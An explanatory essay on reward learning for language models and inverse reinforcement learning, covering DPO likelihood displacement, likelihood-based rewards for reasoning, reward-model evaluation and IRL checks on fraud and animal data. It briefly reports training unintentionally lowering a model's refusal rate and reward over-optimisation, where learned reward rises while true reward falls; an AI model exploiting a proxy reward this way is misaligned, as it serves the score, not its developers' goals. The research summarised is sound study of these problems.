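Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and uses the language model's own probabilities. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning on language models subtracts β times the divergence from the starting model. The best policy under that objective gives each answer a probability of

p(answer) = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z.

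Rearranging gives reward = β × log(p / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt. DPO inserts this expression into the comparison formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the language model directly on the preference data.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.1. If the better one falls to 0.01 and the worse one to 0.0001, the gap grows by 4.6, as intended, but the better answer is now only a tenth as likely as before. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be good or bad.

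Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it in a very simple setting, with one training prompt and single-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" became more likely. The preferred answer became very unlikely in both cases, so its likelihood alone doesn't show which model now gives the opposite answer.

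The explanation relies on how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token has its own list. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's score. In a much simplified version where each list has only one number, "No" might be 2, "Never" 3 and "Yes" −2, where higher means more negative in meaning. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training has to lower the number for the text. Lowering it by 1 reduces the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, so "No" gains 1 relative to "Never", but the score of "Yes" rises by 2.

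The same thing happened with longer answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the training pairs that cause the most displacement, they scored how similar the two answers in each pair were in the model's internal representations. Removing those pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term that keeps the preferred answers likely.

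### Preferred answers that become too likely

Keeping preferred answers likely was already a popular remedy, and the developers of Llama 3.1 used it. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether a higher likelihood improves the model. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, under many settings. At intervals they measured the average log-likelihood of preferred answers from a validation set, then had the models answer 433 other prompts. A reward model scored these responses against those of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

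Models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood did not consistently win more often, and some won less often. At both model sizes, a curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win rate with about a quarter less error than a straight line, which is consistent with quality peaking at a moderate likelihood. A larger gap between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers did not reliably raise the win rate either. With DPO and one of the other methods, an excessive gap was associated with a lower win rate after 1000 training steps.

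Shi and colleagues found that higher likelihood correlates with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood makes answers more varied and helps with unfamiliar prompts. They suggest watching the probabilities the model gives to the ten most likely next tokens. If their total probability falls, or becomes less evenly spread among the ten, the model may be giving too much probability to tokens outside the preferred answers.

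Quality is measured by a learned reward model, so the falling win rates could partly reflect that model's biases. Many of the points also come from the same training runs, so the curve is fitted to fewer independent results than the number of points suggests. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had found a similar pattern a few months earlier, with consistent over-optimisation across three direct alignment methods in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

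### The likelihood of a reference answer as the reward

Later work used likelihood as a reward for reasoning. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Datasets rarely contain such reasoning, so developers use reinforcement learning to train models to produce it, usually with a reward for a correct final answer. This reward requires checking the answer, which is easy for a number but hard for a proof or an essay.

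Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, instead reward reasoning that makes a known reference answer more likely. The model reads the question, writes its reasoning, and receives a reward based on the probability it then gives to the reference answer. They compared several versions of this reward:

- the probability of the whole answer
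- the average probability of its tokens
- the log-probability of the whole answer
- the average log-probability of its tokens
- JEPO, which takes the logarithm of the answer's average probability over several attempts at reasoning

The baselines were ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards exact matches, and supervised fine-tuning on the answers without reasoning. All the experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Two of the datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain math problems with short answers that a program can check. The other two, NuminaProof, which consists of proofs, and Alpaca, which consists of general requests, have long answers.

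The table shows results for the Llama model on MATH. "Top answer" means the model always picks its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training | Correct, top answer | Correct, sampled | Perplexity of reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Reward for exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
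| Reward for probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Reward for log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

Choosing among these models by likelihood would work badly. Supervised fine-tuning makes the reference answers far more likely than training on exact matches does, but the fine-tuned model solves only a third as many problems, and slightly fewer than the original model, whose perplexity is 67.3. The comparison is a little unfair because the fine-tuned model answers without reasoning. But the three models trained by reinforcement learning all reason, and their top answers are about equally accurate even though their perplexities range from 2.2 to 13.9.

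Part of the difference comes from how the two rewards treat uncertainty. Suppose that after its reasoning a model has narrowed a problem down to two answers, with 60% and 40% chances of being right. It maximizes the expected log-probability of the correct answer by giving the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its top answer is then right 60% of the time, but a sampled answer is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. It maximizes the expected probability of the correct answer by always giving the first answer. Sampled answers are then also right 60% of the time, but the log-likelihood is minus infinity whenever the second answer is correct. This would explain why the model trained on log-probability has such low perplexity but loses so much accuracy when it samples.

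### Long answers

Plain probability does not work as a reward for long answers because it is too close to zero. The original Llama model's average log-probability on the NuminaProof proofs is about −1.3 per token, so a 200-token proof has a probability of roughly 10^−113. Doubling this probability still leaves the reward near zero, but it raises the log-probability by 0.69, the same increase as when a probability doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Training with the probability reward left the model's perplexity on these proofs at 3.62, while training with the log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04.

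Supervised fine-tuning also reached 3.04. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only kind of reward that performs well in every setting they tried. For long answers, however, they measure performance by the likelihood of the reference answer, which is also what the training maximises. Nobody graded the models' proofs, so the results show that training increased this likelihood but not whether the proofs improved. On MATH, where they did check the answers, supervised fine-tuning had low perplexity but poor accuracy.

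### Why the reasoning became shorter

Training on log-probability also changed the length of the reasoning. On short-answer problems, the reasoning became shorter at first and then recovered. On long-answer problems it nearly vanished, and the Llama model's reasoning on NuminaProof shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, most of them formatting. Without reasoning, training on the log-probability reward is essentially supervised fine-tuning, which explains the identical perplexities.

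To find out why, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the Llama model from before this training to generate 1000 chains of reasoning for each of 100 questions. They then correlated the length of the reasoning with the probability or log-probability of the reference answer. They did this in two ways, by pooling all the chains and by averaging the correlations within each question. Neither measures whether more probable answers are better.

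| Score of the reference answer | Pooled correlation with length | Average correlation within a question | Length during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, NuminaProof | Slightly positive | Clearly negative | Collapses |
| Log-probability, MATH | Negative | Negative | Falls, then recovers |
| Probability, MATH | Slightly negative | Slightly positive | No collapse |

Pooling can change the sign of the correlation because it mixes differences between questions with differences within them, much as mixing beginners and experts did. The within-question correlation matters here because the training algorithm compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same question. If shorter attempts make the reference answer more likely, the algorithm reinforces shorter attempts. In the table, the reasoning shrinks exactly where the within-question correlation is negative. With only three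 cases, the match could be a coincidence, and it doesn't explain why the reasoning recovers on MATH.

The original model may have been bad at continuing from its own reasoning to a long reference answer, since its perplexity was lower when the answer came straight after the question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore first trained a model to predict the answers after reasoning, without changing the reasoning. In later training, its reasoning settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but its final perplexity was no better than with supervised fine-tuning. Penalising short reasoning, or keeping the model closer to its starting point, also preserved the length but made the reference answers less likely.

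Longer training might change this. In an earlier study, Tang and colleagues trained JEPO for about ten times as long, and it eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning on long answers.

### Accuracy, likelihood and reward variance

When developers train a separate reward model, they usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. A model with higher accuracy can still have a lower likelihood. Suppose one reward model ranks every pair correctly, but always by a margin of 0.1. Its average log-likelihood per comparison is −0.644, barely above the −0.693 of a coin flip. Another ranks only 80% of the pairs correctly, always with a margin of 2, and its average is −0.527. Multiplying the first model's rewards by 20 would give it the higher likelihood, so the problem is the scale of the rewards, as it was with the tripled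 reward.

The size of the margins also matters when a policy trains on the rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, which means that the reward variance (the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers) is low. However accurate the reward model is, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

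Scaling up the rewards increases their variance, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if its largest score differences involve answers the policy never generates. It might give gibberish a very low score and all competent answers about the same high score.

The main experiment used an existing reward model as the true reward, so that real improvement could be measured. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between answers from a public dataset. A sixth was the true reward with the differences between answers' scores shrunk but their ranking unchanged.

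| Share of comparisons from the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each reward. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 when measured on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

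The negative correlations for accuracy depend on the sixth reward model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five, models with higher variance also have higher accuracy on the policy's own answers, and the reported rank correlations imply that this accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the increase in true reward. For accuracy on the dataset's answers, the correlation is −0.3. Five models are too few to establish either figure. The sixth model still proves the main point, that perfect accuracy does not guarantee fast training.

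High variance alone does not ensure large gains in true reward either. When Razin and colleagues tried four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not in true reward. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, so a benchmark that does not account for the language model being trained cannot identify the best reward model for all of them. With longer training, the true reward can level off or fall while the learned reward rises, as with the correlated proxies.

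### Picking answers and training on them

*RewardBench 2* tests how useful accuracy is, using many more reward models. The benchmark has 1865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick answers. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from a separate set of tests, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. They used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones wrote mostly correct answers, which left the reward models little to choose between. The correlation would probably be lower with a stronger language model.

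They then trained a language model on each of 17 reward models, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the language model and its training prompts. Before this training, the language model scored 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Score when picking answers | Score after training |
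|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models built on a different starting model from the language model's had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers, but training the language model with them barely improved it. Among the nine built on the same starting model as the language model, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference after training.

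Malik and colleagues do not give a correlation for these results, but one can calculate it from their table. The correlation between benchmark score and the score after training is 0.72 over all 17 reward models and −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. The benchmark can therefore rule out terrible reward models, but among the others a higher score went with a worse result, mainly because the highest scorers did not match the language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between the scores of top reward models on the original RewardBench and the performance of the language models trained on them.

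Picking the best of 16 finished answers only requires that answer to score highest. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it can lead to answers unlike any in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers from the model they started from. This may be one reason that model family matters, though they did not test this explanation.

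### Recovering a known reward from a language model

Language models also provide a rare chance to check IRL, because developers know which reward they trained a model on. They can treat the model's answers as demonstrations, infer a reward from them and compare it with the one used in training.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with 70 and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward model to the trained models' answers using maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that separates those answers as widely as possible from the original model's. Because this method doesn't fit a likelihood, the results bear on whether IRL can recover a reward at all, and only indirectly on whether likelihood is a good proxy for reward.

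In a small demonstration, the models completed sentences with either a toxic or a harmless adjective. The reported precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.90 on 500 balanced sentences imply that the recovered reward classified about 80% correctly. Its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's tau) was only 0.40, partly because the true reward seems to take just two values on these sentences. If so, half of all pairs are ties, and even perfect separation would give only 0.5 or 0.71, depending on how the formula handles ties.

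In the main experiment, the recovered rewards agreed with human toxicity labels 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly more often than the true reward did. This difference means that the recovered rewards are not exact copies of the true one. They may capture toxicity in general instead of what the training rewarded. If the original classifier had a quirk, such as scoring harmless slang as toxic, a good audit would have to recover that quirk too.

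Joselowitz and colleagues used non-toxic answers from the trained model as good examples and toxic answers from the original model as bad ones. Sorting the answers this way requires already knowing that toxicity is what matters. A reward model fitted to such pairs would learn to detect toxicity even if the language model had been trained for something else, such as politeness. The new language models they trained on the recovered rewards matched or beat the originals on toxicity benchmarks, but training on any competent toxicity detector might have the same effect.

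Likelihood would allow a more direct test, because a language model's probabilities can be calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples. The formula behind DPO gives the reward of any answer as β times the change in its log-probability during training, plus a constant for each prompt. An analyst with both the original and the trained model could calculate this reward for unsorted answers and correlate it with the true reward within each prompt. The formula assumes that training included the KL penalty and reached the best possible policy. Real training usually stops earlier, so the calculated reward would also reflect which parts of the true reward were easiest to learn.

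## Judging a reward model when the true reward is unknown

Developers of a language model can look up the reward they trained it on, but studies of real behaviour, such as that of fraudsters or animals, have no known reward to compare a reward model against. They might instead measure the likelihood of held-out behaviour, the realism of the trajectories the model's policy generates, or how useful those trajectories are for another task. All of these scores can be good even if the inferred goal is wrong.

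### Payment fraud

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses records from the payment company Ant International covering about 1.29 million users. The demonstrations are sequences of payments that end in fraud. The state is the history of payments and their outcomes, and the action is the whole next payment, including the card, device, amount and waiting time. The reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which combine an outcome with the response to it, such as switching cards on the same device after a rejection.

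There are too many possible payments to list, so the policy chooses from 64 candidates at each step. Training alternates between adjusting the weights to match the fraudsters' average features, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and updating the policy. A simulator adapted from the company's risk-control system decides whether each generated payment succeeds.

The main score measures how much the generated sequences help to train fraud detectors. The table compares the IRL policy with behavioural cloning, which directly maximises the likelihood of the fraudsters' payments and chooses from the same kind of candidates. The last row gives the change in the share of all fraud that the company's main detector ranks among the riskiest 2% of cases.

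| Measure | Behavioural cloning | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real fraud, local statistics | 0.316 | 0.560 |
| Distance from real fraud, responses to outcomes | 0.180 | 0.369 |
| Distance from real fraud, two-step patterns | 0.486 | 0.176 |
| Distance from real fraud, reuse of cards and devices | 0.0313 | 0.0540 |
| Real sequences with a similar generated one | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Change in fraud caught | −0.36 points | +1.62 points |

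The cloned policy resembles the fraudsters more closely than the IRL policy does on four of the five measures of realism, but it helped the detectors less on all 12 combinations of detector and metric. The study reports no held-out likelihoods, so it doesn't test likelihood directly, but it does show that the policy that imitates best may not be the most useful. In a 30-day live trial, two detectors trained with the IRL sequences caught 393 more fraudulent payments than the system without them.

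The usefulness of the generated sequences is weak evidence about the fraudsters' goals, because varied sequences can help a detector whatever those goals are. When the experimenters replaced the 16 exploratory candidates with ones based on past fraud, the gain on the main detector fell from 1.62 to 0.57 points. Removing the reward terms that combine outcomes with responses reduced the gain to 0.65 points. Both the reward and the variety of the candidates therefore matter for generating useful sequences.

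The fraud study also uses the reward to interpret one real sequence. It compares the reward of each payment with the average for the candidates and picks out a stretch where the fraudster's choices scored above average. In that stretch, the fraudster rapidly retried a fixed amount on several cards, then retried a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 35 of 885 fraudulent sequences (3.95%) and 4 of 1604 legitimate ones (0.25%).

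The pattern is clearly associated with fraud, but the rule does not use the reward, and an analyst could have written it from the same records. Comparing the rule with others based on stretches that the reward did not pick out would show whether the reward helped find it.

### Meerkats in a zoo

An appendix to *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* applies PIRO to twenty 12-minute videos of meerkats. The state is the animal's zone in the enclosure and its number of close and distant neighbours. The 25 actions are 15 behaviours and moves to 10 zones. The model uses one policy for all the meerkats, and each demonstration is a 30-step segment.

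The score is the error in how often the simulated meerkats visit each zone. PIRO had the lowest error, and the paper concludes that the method can reproduce meerkat trajectories with high similarity. The score does not support such a broad claim, because visit frequencies leave out the order and duration of visits. A real meerkat might forage for five minutes and then spend five minutes on the mound, while a simulated one switches between foraging and the mound at every step. Both spend half their time in each place, so the error would be zero.

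The appendix contains no conclusion about what meerkats want, which is sensible given this score. Any such conclusion would also be risky because the model uses one policy for all the animals. If half of them always preferred the mound and the other half always preferred the foraging area, the model would represent the average meerkat as having no preference.

### Comparing likelihood with baselines and a ceiling

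A held-out likelihood means little without a baseline. With 25 actions, choosing at random gives a log-likelihood of −3.22 per step, which is easy to beat. Suppose a meerkat repeats its last action 90% of the time. A rule that doesn't represent goals, but gives repetition a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other 24 actions, scores −0.64. A reward model that scores −1.5 would be far better than chance but worse than this rule.

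This comparison can show that the state is missing information. The meerkat model's state does not include the animal's previous behaviour, so even a perfect reward could not fully account for repeated behaviour.

An analyst can also estimate the likelihood ceiling without assuming anything about goals, if the same states recur often enough. The method is to count how often the demonstrators take each action in each state, then use those frequencies as predictions. On the data used for counting, the predictions are expected to score above the ceiling, because they also fit the noise. On fresh data they are expected to score below it. With 25 actions and 200 visits to a state, each gap is about 0.06 nats, so the two scores locate the ceiling quite precisely. (Any action missing from the counts needs a small probability, to avoid a score of minus infinity.)

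A reward model that scores well below the ceiling fits the demonstrations poorly, perhaps because its features are inadequate or its choice rule is wrong. Reaching the ceiling is informative only if the model could have failed to. Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that a reward with a separate number for every state and action can reproduce almost any behaviour, whereas the linear reward in the fraud study could have failed. Even when failure is possible, a wrong reward can reach the ceiling. The closest fit to the habitual driver reached it exactly but ranked the worst road first.

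### Planting a known reward

Another check is to simulate demonstrators with a known reward and see whether the method recovers it. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* does this on a 7-by-7 grid where the reward is minus the distance to a target. The learned reward looks very similar to the true one on a heat map. PIRO earned −8.48, slightly better than the expert's −9.24.

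This test can reveal programming errors, insufficient data and features that cannot express the goal. But recovering a smooth reward on 49 squares is weak evidence about a model of payments or meerkats. A more relevant test would use the same features, candidates and amount of data as the field study.

Another useful test is to simulate fraudsters with a reward of zero, who choose randomly among their candidates. If the fitted reward still strongly favours switching cards, the method is producing a preference that the simulated fraudsters don't have.

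Planted-reward tests often miss a wrong choice rule because the simulated demonstrators tend to choose as the method assumes. An analyst can avoid this by also simulating biased demonstrators. Suppose a simulated driver has true returns of 2, 1 and 0 for roads A, B and C, with habit bonuses of 0, h and 2h. A maximum-entropy model that ignores habit infers returns of 2, 1 + h and 2h, up to a constant, so its ranking reverses when h exceeds 1. The simulation shows how strong a habit must be to overturn the conclusion, but it doesn't measure real drivers' habits.

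### The spread of plausible rewards

Bayesian IRL produces a distribution over rewards, weighting each by its prior plausibility and by how well it explains the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues use this distribution to estimate how badly a policy could do. They sample many rewards from it and, for each one, calculate how much return the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward. They then estimate a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, with a margin for sampling error.

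For example, someone shows a robot how to set a table by placing a vase in the centre. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. If there is a 10% probability that they want it above a cup, a policy that always places it in the centre can have a large 95th-percentile loss even though it is perfect under the most probable reward.

Brown and colleagues also tried this on a simulated three-lane motorway, using people's keyboard driving as demonstrations and specifying no true reward. As they added demonstrations, the states with the highest estimated risk shifted to rarer situations. A useful measure of uncertainty should behave this way, but without a true reward, this does not show that the estimated losses were accurate.

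The range can also reveal features that the demonstrations give no information about. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021), a person drove a simulated robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass but no mud. Maximum-entropy IRL gave asphalt a weight of 0.567, grass −0.304 and mud 0. The weight for mud had stayed at its starting value, but as a result the learned reward favored mud over grass.

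Ellis and colleagues instead considered 64 reward functions, with each weight set to −2, −1, 0 or 1. Uncertainty, measured from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely unknown), was close to 0 for asphalt, 0.974 for grass and 0.981 for mud. The table shows the share of time the robot spent in mud on three test routes, averaged over five runs each. The informed prior includes a prespecified preference over terrains.

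| Method | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian, informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Avoiding mud made the second route about 60% longer, but hardly changed the length of the third.

The robot's caution depended on the allowed weights as well as on the measured uncertainty. Both uncertainties were below the 0.99 threshold that would have triggered the lowest weight, so the robot used the average of the plausible weights. The four allowed values average −0.5, so a terrain whose weight the data don't constrain tends to get a negative one. If the allowed values had run from −1 to 2, the average would have been +0.5. The driver avoided grass, but its average weight was −0.258, which is higher than −0.5, so the method seems to have learned little from that avoidance.

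A narrow range of rewards can still be wrong, because the calculation assumes one choice rule. For the habitual driver, more demonstrations narrow the range around the wrong reward. The estimated loss also depends on the environment. Uncertainty between the true and shaped rewards causes no loss in the original corridor, but it can cause a loss of 1, the entire return, in the altered one. An analyst who plans to use a reward in another environment should therefore calculate the losses there.

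### Changing the environment

A more direct check is to use the reward in a changed environment. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* learns a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, then adds random wind and trains a new policy on the same reward. Most of the pictured landings succeed. This check can expose a reward that works only under the original dynamics, but it requires knowing what counts as a good landing.

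When nobody knows the demonstrators' goal, an analyst can instead observe them after the environment changes and check whether the reward fitted to their earlier behaviour predicts their new behaviour. In the fraud study, for example, an analyst could fit a reward to payments made before the risk rules changed, then measure the likelihood of the fraudsters' later choices under that reward.

The change has to affect the competing explanations differently. The next table compares two explanations of the habitual driver's behavior that fit the original journeys equally well.

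| Change | Prediction if the driver prefers C | Prediction if the driver prefers A but has a strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Road C closes | A 40%, B 60% | A 40%, B 60% |
| Move to a new town with three similar roads | A 20%, B 30%, C 50% | A 67%, B 24%, C 9% |

The analyst learns nothing by closing the old road, because the habit still affects the choice between the other two roads. Observing the driver in a new town distinguishes the explanations if the driver doesn't keep the habit there. But a driver who wrongly believes that all motorways are jammed would avoid the new motorway too, and the wrong reward would correctly predict that choice.

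### Reading the reward's terms

If a reward is readable, like the HalfCheetah formula, a person can check it for terms that make no sense. This can reveal an obvious error, such as a reward for crashing, but terms that look sensible can still be misleading.

In the fraud study, a weight depends on the candidates as well as on the fraudsters' preferences. It can be small even when a preference is strong, if the candidates already reflect that preference. At each step, 48 of the 64 candidates copy changes that fraudsters made in similar circumstances, and the other 16 are exploratory. Suppose fraudsters switch cards after 80% of rejections. If 80% of the 48 copied candidates and half of the exploratory ones also switch cards, then 72.5% of all the candidates do, and under the maximum-entropy model a reward of about 0.42 for switching is enough to raise that share to 80%. If only half of all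 the candidates switched cards, the reward would have to be 1.39.

Features that occur together cause another problem. The weights start at zero and change according to the gap between the fraudsters' features and the policy's. If quick retries always used the same amount, the speed and repeated-amount features would get equal weights, even if fraudsters cared only about speed.

### Counterfactual trajectories

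A neural-network reward has no short formula to read, but a person can compare the scores it gives to different behaviour. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) take part of a trajectory, generate an alternative from the same starting state, and show both with their average rewards. If driving straight scores 4 and swerving scores 2, for instance, the reward probably penalises swerving.

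Their search looks for pairs that differ a lot in reward but are otherwise similar, and also favours short, varied and realistic examples that start at important decisions. They tested it on one reward, learned by adversarial IRL, in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. To measure how informative the pairs were, they trained a neural network on 800 of them, using 46 handmade features, and tested how well it predicted the rewards of unseen trajectories.

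The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, so they explained at most 36% of its variance, even though the search worked much better than choosing alternatives at random. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples, that the features lost information, or that the examples covered too few situations. They also found that the learned reward was noisy, with different scores for apparently similar situations. They did not test the explanations on people, who may learn from them quite differently than the network does.

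Short comparisons can also make reward shaping look like a real preference. The examples found by the best search averaged only 2.76 steps. In the corridor, the shaped reward scores a first step forward above leaving by the side door, although the true reward scores them equally. This comparison would wrongly suggest that the agent likes walking forward for its own sake.

Counterfactual trajectories can expose a wrong choice rule if the demonstrator can judge them. If the model prefers the old road to the motorway, the habitual driver could explain that the motorway is better and that they take the old road only out of habit. This check is impossible with meerkats, which cannot answer, and unreliable with fraudsters, who have little reason to answer honestly.
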